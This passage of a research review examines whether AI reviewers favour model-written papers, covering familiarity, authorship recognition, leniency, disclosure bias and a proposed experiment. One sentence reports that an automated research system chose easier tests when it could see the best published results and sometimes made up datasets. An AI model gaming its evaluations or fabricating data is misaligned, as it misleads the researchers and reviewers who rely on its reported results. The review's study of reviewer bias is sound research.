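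*Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that correcting a judge's reliance on surface cues can lower its accuracy. It used RM-Bench, a test of reward models in which style favours the better answer on easy items and the worse answer on hard ones. A correction aimed only at length raised accuracy on the hard items from 42.0% to 72.0%, but lowered it on the easy items from 87.6% to 46.3%. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the average score fell from 74.0 to 64.6. These figures come from a single run. A correction based on more than length lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 1.5 points, but raised accuracy on the hard items by only 12.2 points.

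Surface features can still mislead a judge. To test this, *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A judge that uses length as a hint will do well on typical pairs and badly on these. Fein and colleagues therefore allow a reward model to consider length, as long as adding words to a correct answer doesn't change the verdict when the other answer is wrong.

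## What does each explanation predict when a model reviews a manuscript?

Suppose five authors write up the same finished study. They are a language model called A1, its sibling A2, another developer's model B1, a person, and a second person whose draft B1 then polishes. Their manuscripts contain the same methods, results and claims, and none lists its author. A1 then reviews all five.

Each row of the table shows the scores A1 would give on a ten-point scale if only that row's explanation were true. The last column instead shows the score B1 would give A1's manuscript. All the numbers are invented. The fair score is 5.0 for every manuscript, except in the row for earned preference, where some authors explain the study better than others.

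| Explanation | A1's text | A2's text | B1's text | Person's text | Person's text, polished by B1 | A1's text, reviewed by B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Recognition of the exact model | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Recognition of the developer | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shared habits | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
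| Learned reward | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Earned preference | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Leniency | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

### Where the predictions come from

The familiarity scores assume that A1's perplexity is 4 for its own manuscript, 5 for A2's, 6 for B1's, 9 for the polished one and 12 for the person's, and that its score follows a simple rule:

$$\text{score} = 5 + \ln\left(\frac{12}{\text{perplexity}}\right)$$

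The scores fall gradually, with no sharp break between A1's own text and other text. Manuscripts with the same perplexity under A1 should get the same score. If a person wrote one with a perplexity of 6, A1 would give it 5.7, the same score as B1's manuscript.

This rule also penalises unusual notation and ideas, whoever the author is. Human reviewers seem to slightly favour surprising papers. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) compared the perplexity of abstracts with reviewers' ratings of 8,005 conference papers. Papers with more surprising (higher-perplexity) abstracts got slightly higher ratings, though the correlation was as low as 0.03, and award-winning papers were more surprising than the rest. A model that favours familiar text should therefore rate surprising papers lower than human reviewers do, even if people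 wrote all of them.

The recognition explanation predicts a sudden drop instead of a gradual fall. It also predicts that the score can change with what A1 is told about who wrote the manuscript. A1's manuscript should lose its extra point if researchers tell A1 that a person wrote it, and the person's manuscript should gain the point if they tell A1 that it was the author. Predictability and style can't explain such changes because the text stays the same.

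If shared habits are responsible, all model-written text should score higher, and the family premium should depend on how much training two models share. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the copies. The bias score was 23.6%. In a balanced contest, a copy would then win about 62% of the time under the judge that wrote its training answers and 38% under the other. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge and the writer of those answers were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. A1 might therefore favour a rival's model that was trained on A1's answers over an older model from its own family that wasn't.

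A model also doesn't always favor text from models by the same developer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favored text from their own model families, but found no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges.

In the row for learned reward, A1 adds 0.3 points for each of three features, such as confident claims, a list of contributions and a tidy summary after each section. A1 and A2 each use two of these features, while B1 uses all three in its own manuscript and adds all three to the one it polishes. A1 therefore scores both of those manuscripts above its own. Removing the features from B1's manuscript should remove its gain, and adding them to the person's manuscript should produce the same gain.

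An earned preference should match the judgments of experts who don't know who wrote the manuscript. Other competent reviewers should agree too, so the last column matches the first.

In the table, leniency raises every score equally, but some reviewers may be lenient only towards weak papers. Suppose A1's score is 3 plus half the fair score. A paper that deserves a 6 gets a 6, and one that deserves a 3 gets a 4.5. If model-written papers deserve 3 on average and human-written papers deserve 6, A1 will overrate the model-written ones by 1.5 points on average and the human-written ones not at all. This looks like favouritism, although A1 would be just as generous to an equally weak paper by a person.

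Model reviewers avoid extreme scores. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and score them from 1 to 4. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72.

### Can a reviewer tell which model wrote a manuscript?

The table has two rows for recognition because a reviewer may be able to identify text from its developer's models without being able to identify its own text. The models Bai and colleagues tested were no better than chance at naming the model that wrote a text, but newer models are much better at naming the developer.

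In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of options. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 97.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. But it never named the exact model behind any text from the 24 models released in 2026. The five models usually named an older model from the same developer.

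A Claude reviewer may therefore recognise that a Claude model wrote a manuscript without being able to tell whether that model was itself or a sibling. If recognition raises the score, A1's and A2's manuscripts should gain equally. From the scores alone, this would look the same as a family premium caused by shared style.

Some models also write so much like another developer's model that reviewers may confuse the two. Three of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with reports that both companies trained models on Claude's output. A Claude reviewer might favour Kimi K3's manuscripts because it misattributes them to Claude, or because the two models share writing habits. A label naming a human author should remove this preference only if misattribution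 caused it.

Programs that identify the source of a text also have difficulty distinguishing models of the same family. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple classifier identified the model family for 80.4% of texts but the individual model for only 49.6%. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that its method's errors were concentrated among models of the same family.

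Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) included academic writing in their tests for *Who's Behind the Text?*. They adapted a language model separately to the writing of each of five model families, then attributed each new text to the family whose version predicted it best. The method was right 99.7% of the time for familiar kinds of text from familiar models. Accuracy fell to 84.3% for newer models from the same families, and to 74.3% when the kind of text was also new. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

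This method identifies authors by how predictable a text is, so predictability could produce both familiarity and recognition. A reviewer might rate a manuscript highly because it is predictable, or because the reviewer recognizes the author from that predictability.

The texts in Ko and colleagues' tests were 90 to 220 words long, and none of these studies asked models to identify which model wrote a full-length scientific paper. A long paper gives more clues, but its technical vocabulary may leave less room for a model's habits. Word choice seems to matter a great deal for identification, since *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers could still tell models apart after the words were shuffled.

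Longer texts did help when Desai and colleagues asked models to name human authors. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 13.8% of stories shorter than 500 words and 43.3% of those longer than 4,000. However, in all of these tests, as in the earlier recognition tests, researchers asked the models directly about authorship.

### What changes from short answers to papers?

Perplexity is a blunter measure for a paper than for a short answer. In an invented example, a paper has 10,000 tokens. Of these, 7,000 are equations, numbers, citations and technical terms that every version must contain, and their average negative log-probability is 2.0. The other 3,000 are ordinary wording, where the average is 0.9 if A1 wrote the text and 1.5 if a person did. For the whole paper, the averages are

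$$\frac{7{,}000 \times 2.0 + 3{,}000 \times 0.9}{10{,}000} = 1.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7{,}000 \times 2.0 + 3{,}000 \times 1.5}{10{,}000} = 1.85$$

These correspond to perplexities of 5.3 and 6.4, whereas the ordinary wording alone would give 2.5 and 4.5. Familiarity should therefore give a smaller advantage than it does for short answers if a reviewer responds to the average over the whole paper, but the advantage could be just as large if the reviewer responds mainly to the wording.

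Perplexity also depends heavily on a paper's subject. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. Comparing different papers may therefore measure a reviewer's response to their topics more than to their prose, so researchers need to compare several versions of the same paper.

A low average surprise doesn't mean that a paper's argument holds together either. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 10% of tokens in a collection of government reports depended strongly on distant parts of the text. A conclusion that contradicts a table twenty pages earlier may therefore barely change the average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a theoretical version of this problem in which a model makes confident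 mistakes on a text while its average surprise stays close to zero.

**Mixed authorship.** Real papers often mix human and model writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that by December 2025, models had helped write 89% of biomedical papers in a large open collection. In passages of equal length, it found signs of this help in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. A model reviewer's preference for model text could therefore affect how it judges a paper's interpretation more than how it judges the methods.

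Few authors disclose this help. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 show traces of a model, but only 0.81% declare its use. Suppose a reviewer gives an extra point to any paper that a model helped write. If 54% of the papers in a supposedly human group had such help, fully model-written papers would score only 0.46 points higher on average because of this preference.

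Detectors can't fully sort these papers. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, ran the detector Pangram on the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram gave 28.2% of them a score of 100%, meaning that every passage seemed to contain some AI-generated text, but not that a model wrote the whole paper.

A manuscript's ideas may also come from a model and its prose from a person, or the reverse. Desai and colleagues asked models to identify the source of each separately. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2's average accuracy was 97% for ideas and 94% for prose. A model reviewing a paper could therefore respond to signs that a model came up with the argument, even if a person has rewritten every sentence.

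**Memory.** Papers from before 2022 avoid most of this uncertainty about authorship, but a model reviewer may have seen them in training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers whose ICLR 2026 decisions were already public. The model named the first author of 27 and gave no wrong names. Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of the decided papers and accepted all of them, when about five acceptances would have been expected. However, it also said it recognised papers that first appeared months after its release.

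Other studies found less evidence that memory matters. GPT-5.5 recognised many of the test papers in Konan, Liu and Liu's *PaperScorer* (2026), but it predicted the decisions on them no more accurately than those on the other papers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which covers finance and accounting, a model given the titles of the finance papers gave the publication status of 96% of them as unknown.

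Memorization could hide a reviewing model's preference for model text. A published paper is more predictable to the model if it was in the training data, and the model may also have learned that the paper was a success. Both effects would favor human papers in a comparison with newly generated ones.

Removing the authors' names doesn't solve this problem. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 could name at least one author for 76% of 34 recent papers on language processing when given their main text. A model reviewer may therefore connect a human paper with a well-known researcher, which it can't do for a paper that a model produced on its own.

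**Differences in the research.** Papers from systems that run a whole research project differ from human papers in their ideas as well as their wording. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that 78.4% of such systems' ideas mainly combined elements of the papers the systems had been given. In a manual check of 20 projects, 17 of the systems' ideas fitted this pattern and none of the corresponding human ideas did. If combinations of known ideas are easier to predict, a reviewer that prefers familiar text would favour them even when a person had written the prose.

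These systems' research may also be weaker than it first appears. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their promise than human ideas when researchers carry them out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easier tests when it could see the best published results, and sometimes made up datasets. A reviewer that misses these problems will overrate the systems' papers, but it may be just as likely to miss them in a person's work.

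### Which comparisons can't separate the explanations?

The simplest experiment compares model-written papers with human-written ones. If A1 scores its own manuscript above the person's, every explanation in the table except leniency could account for the result. If A1 scores B1's manuscript above the person's, familiarity, shared habits, learned reward and earned preference all remain possible. In studies of real papers, such as *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), differences in the research and mixed authorship could also affect the scores.

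If A1 rewrites a human paper and then reviews both versions, the research stays the same. But the rewrite changes the author, the predictability and the surface features at once, and it may also make the paper clearer. Adding a version by B1 helps only if B1's writing is equally clear and has the same surface features.

The panel studies compare A1's and B1's reviews of the same manuscript, so they miss any taste that both reviewers share. If A1 scores its own manuscript higher than B1 does, the reason could be familiarity, recognition or habits specific to A1's family. It could also be leniency, which varies greatly even between models from the same family. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 82% of one set of ICLR papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave them to only 12% of the same set.

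*CoEval* (2026), a tool for ranking models, cancels out leniency by comparing how related and unrelated judges choose between the same two models. But the result doesn't show why a judge favours a related model.

A link between scores and perplexity is also hard to interpret, because familiarity and learned reward could each explain it. It may not even show that the text is more familiar to the reviewer than to other models. Zhang and Evans compared five open models and found that every pair ranked papers by perplexity in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93, so a paper that is predictable to A1 is usually predictable to other models.

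### A design that could separate them

A better experiment would start with unpublished studies. For each, the researchers would prepare a complete record of the methods, results, claims and citations, and every author would write from it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a simpler method, generating papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. This is enough to study style, but a model working from an abstract has to supply missing details, so the content would differ from the original.

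Using new papers also makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. *PRISM* (2026), a test of model reviewers, uses papers released after the models' reported training cutoffs, where known, but warns that later training could still have included them. Keeping the manuscripts offline until the reviews are finished would be safer.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. At least two models from each of several developers write up every study, along with several people. One related and one unrelated model also polish each human draft.
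2. Experts who don't know the authors check that the versions contain the same claims and rate how well each explains them.
3. Every model reviews every version in a new conversation. It gives a score and estimates what percentage of submissions the paper would beat.
4. The reviewers repeat the task with labels that name the reviewer, another model or a person as the author. Each label is true for some manuscripts and false for others.
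5. An editor adds rewarded features to half the manuscripts by each kind of author and removes them from the rest. The reviewers then score the edited versions.

The percentage estimates matter because scores on a short scale can hide real differences between papers. Using papers that had already been accepted or rejected, Guo measured how often GPT-6.1 Sol placed an accepted paper above a rejected one, counting ties as half. Its ratings placed the accepted paper higher 49% of the time, no better than chance, while its percentage estimates did so 66% of the time.

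The label test follows the method of *Prestige over merit* (2025), which had a model review the same manuscript repeatedly while changing only details about its author. Adding more models would increase the test's statistical power more than repeating each review, as Žatuchin's calculation showed.

The researchers could analyse the unlabelled reviews by extending the earlier two-way model:

$$\text{score}_{rt} = a_r + q_t + o\,[\text{own}] + f\,[\text{sibling's}] - k\,u_{rt} + \text{error}$$

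Here $a_r$ is reviewer $r$'s leniency, and $q_t$ is everything the reviewers agree on about manuscript $t$. The own-model premium is $o$, and the family premium is $f$. $u_{rt}$ is how surprising manuscript $t$ is to reviewer $r$ compared with the other reviewers, and $k$ is how strongly this lowers the score.

If the premiums $o$ and $f$ shrink to zero once the analysis includes $u_{rt}$, they are closely tied to familiarity. A preference for model text that all the reviewers share would be hidden in $q_t$, so to find it the researchers would compare $q_t$ with the experts' ratings. If the difference varies with the edited features regardless of who wrote the manuscript, learned reward is the better explanation.

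Even this analysis wouldn't show that familiarity causes a higher score. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own adjustment for predictability. A stronger test would change the reviewer instead of the manuscript, as in the earlier proposal to train a judge on a harmless phrase.

Many mathematical ideas have two equally good notations. Researchers could train one copy of a reviewer on ordinary text in notation X and another on the same text in notation Y, with no examples of reviewing. Both copies would then review the same paper in both notations. Suppose the copy trained on X gives the two versions 5.6 and 5.3, while the copy trained on Y gives them 5.4 and 5.5:

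$$\text{familiarity effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(5.6-5.3)-(5.4-5.5)\right] = 0.2$$

This test cancels out any general advantage of one notation and either copy's leniency, leaving the average gain from familiar notation. Researchers must be able to train the reviewer and, for the perplexity measurements, access its token probabilities, so the results might not apply to closed commercial models.

The researchers could also find out when in the review a premium arises. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from models' written critiques and had other models turn the critiques into new scores. With the same models doing the scoring, replacing Claude Opus 4.6's critiques with Claude Opus 5.5's lowered the share of accepting scores by 35 percentage points. In the same way, B1 could score A1's critique of A1's own manuscript. If the premium remains, A1 probably found fewer faults in its own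 text or described them more gently. If it disappears, A1 probably added it when choosing the score.

Experts could still share the reviewers' taste for fluent prose, which would affect their ratings. For a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose, the researchers could plant the same error in every version of a study, such as a conclusion that contradicts a table, and count how often each reviewer finds it. If A1 missed the error more often in its own manuscript than in B1's, and B1 missed it more often in its own than in A1's, that would be evidence of a harmful bias.

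## Do model reviewers favour model-written papers?

Researchers have looked for this bias in real conference reviews, in simulated peer review and in experiments that change only a paper's statement about AI use. In the real reviews, model-assisted reviewers seem more lenient towards model-assisted papers, but most of this difference disappears when researchers compare reviews of the same paper. Leniency towards weak papers would produce a difference of about the size that remains. In the simulations, model-written papers keep a small advantage that leniency alone doesn't explain. None of these studies clearly shows a reviewer favouring papers from its own model family.

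### Real conference reviews

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They didn't know which authors and reviewers had used a model, so they estimated this from word choice. Their detector uses word frequencies from human text and from text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and finds the mixture of human and model frequencies that best fits a document. They counted a paper or review as model-assisted if model text made up more than 15% of the mixture.

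By this measure, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were model-assisted. The main analysis covers ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. The table shows the average ratings on ICLR's 1-to-10 scale.

| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

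Model-assisted reviewers gave higher ratings than other reviewers to both model-assisted and unassisted papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. A regression that adjusted for subject area gave the same figure (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53). A shared preference for model text would produce this pattern.

However, these figures compare different papers. The model-assisted papers that happened to get model-assisted reviews may have been better than those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues therefore turned to the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind, and calculated a difference for each paper $i$:

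$$\Delta_i = \text{average model-assisted rating}_i - \text{average human rating}_i$$

The average difference was 0.34 for the 405 model-assisted papers and 0.24 for the rest. The extra leniency towards model-assisted papers had shrunk from 0.38 points to 0.10, with a p-value of 0.058. That p-value comes from a test for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

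The ratings were recorded after the reviewers had seen and discussed one another's reviews, which tends to pull scores together. This may have hidden a real difference between the two kinds of reviewer.

### How leniency can look like favouritism

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether this leniency depended on the paper's quality. For each paper, they set aside one human review at random, used its rating as a rough measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside rating was 3 or lower, model-assisted reviewers scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviewers. For papers with higher set-aside ratings, the gap was close to zero.

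Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality band but only 2.2% of the highest, so leniency towards weak papers will help them more often than other papers.

The published counts allow a rough check of whether this is enough to explain the result. About 52% of the model-assisted papers fell in the lowest band, compared with 27.5% of the others. Suppose model-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in that band and nothing to any other paper. The model-assisted papers would then gain, on average,

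$$0.52 \times 0.45 - 0.275 \times 0.45 \approx 0.11$$

points more than the rest. That is as large as the whole difference found within papers. It is much smaller than the original 0.38, so most of that figure probably came from comparing papers of different quality.

If leniency fully explains the more favourable treatment of model-assisted papers, the difference should vanish among papers of similar quality. The table shows the difference in each quality band, again comparing reviews of the same paper.

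| Set-aside human rating | Number of model-assisted papers | Extra kindness (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.04 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.37 | 0.14 |

No band shows a significant difference. But the groups are small, so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of a few tenths of a point. One reviewer's rating is also a noisy measure of quality.

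The evidence is also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues ran a separate regression for each quality band, they found that model reviewers gave model-written papers of middling quality about 0.5 points extra, a significant effect. But that regression compares different papers, so it has the same weakness as the original estimate, and the comparison within papers is more trustworthy.

Accepted papers offer another check, since few of them are weak. Among accepted ICLR papers, the regression estimated the extra kindness at 0.13 points (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.39). Sharma and colleagues describe the results from NeurIPS and ICML, where most of the available papers are accepted ones, as similar. However, at NeurIPS 2025 the regression gave a significant difference of 0.18 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.03), while the comparison within papers gave a nonsignificant 0.15 (p = 0.10).

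The detector limits all these results. It relies on vocabulary typical of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text by Claude or Gemini. Its word frequencies come from abstracts, but the researchers applied it to whole papers and reviews. If papers classed as human-written included undetected model help, any favouritism would look smaller than it is. Also, only 685 of the 74,414 ICLR pairs combined a model-assisted paper with a model-assisted review.

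A person also chose the score in most of these reviews. Some reviewers may have used a model to assess the paper and others only to correct their grammar, so the data can't show how a model alone would score the papers.

### Reviews by GPT-4o alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of which were model-assisted. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data probably included the original reviews.

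GPT-4o rated the model-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers had, and the other papers 1.62 points higher. The 0.63-point difference is statistically significant and six times the difference found within papers for human reviewers who had model help.

It still isn't good evidence of favouritism, because GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that always gives the same score will exceed the human ratings by the most on the papers that people rate lowest. At ICLR 2025, human reviewers rated model-assisted papers about 0.9 points lower than other papers. If that was also true of these 540, GPT-4o scored the model-assisted papers about 0.3 points lower than the rest (0.63 − 0.9). It would then have ranked the two groups in the same order as the human reviewers did, with a smaller gap between them.

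Among accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups were similar, the difference was −0.04 points at ICLR, +0.03 at NeurIPS and +0.02 at ICML. None of these differences was significant.

This result is also relevant to the family premium, because the detector picks out papers with GPT-like vocabulary. A GPT-4o reviewer that favoured its family's style, or text it found predictable, should have favoured these papers, but it didn't favour them among accepted papers. However, a paper can pass the 15% threshold with mostly human text, so there may have been too little model-written text for such a bias to have much effect.

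GPT-4o's leniency also depended on its task. When it acted as an area chair, the person who reads the reviews and recommends a decision, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's leniency in one role and subtract it from its scores in another.

### Papers written by DeepSeek

Few of the papers in those conference data came entirely from a model. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review to compare 100 human submissions to ICLR with model-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the ideas for the model-written papers, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. The current version of the study uses three newer models as reviewers.

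Each reviewing model wrote three reviews with ratings, replied to them as the authors, revised the three ratings and then gave a final rating as area chair. A paper's score was the average of all seven ratings, and a score of 6 or more counted as acceptance. On a separate set of human papers, half of them accepted, this rule matched the real decision 80% of the time for GPT-5.5, 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

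| Reviewer | Human papers, average score | DeepSeek's papers, average score | Advantage | Accepted, human → DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 | 47% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 | 49% → 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 | 47% → 71% |

All three reviewers preferred DeepSeek's papers. Leniency towards weak papers can narrow the score gap between a worse group and a better one, but it can't make the worse group score higher. If DeepSeek's papers were worse than the human ones, something else must have raised their scores.

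DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave model-written papers an advantage of 0.17 points, below the 0.24 average of the other two reviewers. If reviewers favoured their own model family, its advantage should have been the largest. The simulation therefore fits a shared preference for model text, or one justified by the papers' quality, better than favouritism within a family.

This is a weak test of that favouritism, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a later generation than the models that wrote the papers, and its preferences may have changed. In the experiments on preference leakage, the bias was small when the judge and the model that generated the training answers came from different series in one family. All the model-written papers came from one family, so the researchers couldn't check whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have rated papers by another company's model even lower. The order of the reviewers also depends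 on the measure, and by acceptance rate GPT-5.5 favoured DeepSeek's papers least.

### Did DeepSeek's papers deserve their scores?

Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, to judge the 15 pairs in which the DeepSeek paper had the largest advantage, about 0.8 points on average. Two judges compared each pair without knowing who had written the papers. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and DeepSeek's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

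That is 17 votes to 10. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, even if all the votes were independent. The choice of pairs matters more, because any reviewer makes random errors, and those errors are most likely to have favoured DeepSeek in the pairs with the largest gaps. People would tend to disagree with even an unbiased reviewer on such pairs. The check shows that the models' largest preferences were unreliable, but not that people preferred the human papers across all 100 pairs.

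The researchers also removed figures, references and appendices before showing people the papers. This probably hurt the human-written papers more than the model-written ones, so people might have preferred the human-written papers by a slightly larger margin if they had seen the full versions.

DeepSeek's papers were also unusual because the system predicted their results without anyone running the experiments. To prevent spectacular results, Li and colleagues limited each predicted improvement to the size of the improvement in the matching human paper. But even modest invented results can be attractive, because they can support every claim and contain none of the odd failures that real experiments produce. A reviewer that likes clean results would favour these papers no matter who had written the prose.

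The ideas also differed, because the two papers in a pair shared only a topic. Some of the human papers exposed failures, biases or security risks in existing models, while DeepSeek's papers tended to propose something positive. Li and colleagues compared papers about such problems with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the papers about problems 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower. Some of the advantage of DeepSeek's papers may therefore come from the model reviewers' bias against papers about problems.

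### Polishing and revising human papers

Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by having a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. With 40% of the text rewritten, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

This gain of 0.25 points is about as large as the advantage of DeepSeek's complete papers, so wording alone may be enough to produce an advantage of that size. Familiarity, shared habits, learned reward and clearer writing can all explain the gain, but equal leniency towards all papers can't. Recognition could also have contributed if the same model did the polishing and the reviewing, but Li and colleagues don't name either model.

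The effect of revision is less clear. Li and colleagues had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to their reviews, then had the same reviewers score them again. Depending on the reviewer, human-written papers gained 0.26 to 0.30 points and DeepSeek's papers gained 0.27 to 0.43.

If model wording were responsible, the human papers should have gained more, because DeepSeek's papers already had that wording. However, the model was instructed to keep each paper's style, so the revision may have changed the wording too little to matter. Some of the gain came from real improvements, since human annotators judged that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 criticisms that a change to the text could address. Some of it was probably chance, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time.

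### What if the paper says that AI wrote it?

From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a statement of how the authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 real submissions and replaced only this statement. Some versions said that the authors had used no AI. Others said that AI had helped with writing, code or research, that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step, or that an AI had done everything.

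Five language models and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating, reviewed the papers. The language models either gave ratings immediately or wrote a full review first. Together, the six reviewers produced 23,652 reviews.

Statements about AI help with writing, code or research changed the average rating by between −0.07 and +0.13 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and none of the changes was significant. The table shows the effect of the two stronger statements, compared with the statement that the authors used no AI.

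| Reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, after a review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
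| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer marked papers down when the statement said that AI had done all the work. For the AI agent, only Jev, Sonnet and Argon marked papers down significantly. Writing a review first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for a paper written by AI from 4.12 points to 0.51.

These results make one version of the recognition account unlikely. If models favoured model-written papers because they noticed that a model had written them, disclosing this should have raised the scores, but it lowered them. A preference for such papers would have to come from the text itself, and it would have to be strong enough to outweigh this penalty when authors disclose that a model wrote the paper.

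The experiment doesn't test whether a reviewer favours a paper it believes it wrote, because "generative AI tools" could mean any model. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier experiments, in which judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own.

Leysen and colleagues came closer to that question with versions that named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When giving only a rating, Claude Haiku took off 0.07 points for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini. Gemini Flash took off 0.12 for Gemini and 0.19 for Claude. Both took off less for their own family, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took off 0.11 for Gemini and only 0.04 for Claude. On average, the two Gemini reviewers showed no preference between Gemini and Claude, which leaves only Haiku's small preference for Claude. These differences could be noise, because the researchers compared each version with the statement of no AI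 use and didn't test the named agents against one another.

A lower score could be fair, since a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers had just read those experiments and took off points without checking anything further. Some of the penalty could also be for an omission in the wording, since the statement that AI did everything was the only one describing AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content.

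Small penalties can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one model review, and let one accepted paper at a time disclose an AI agent. When the reviewers gave only ratings, Argon rejected 16 percentage points more of these papers with the disclosure than in a second review without it. For Sonnet, the increase was 18 points, although its average penalty was less than half as large. Sonnet's two reviews of a paper rarely differ, so a small shift is larger relative to the usual variation between them.

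### Do models favour model-written reviews?

Some conferences now give model-written reviews to the people who decide which papers to accept, and researchers use models to grade such reviews. A model that favours model-written text might overrate these reviews too.

Model-written reviews can deserve good grades. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer.

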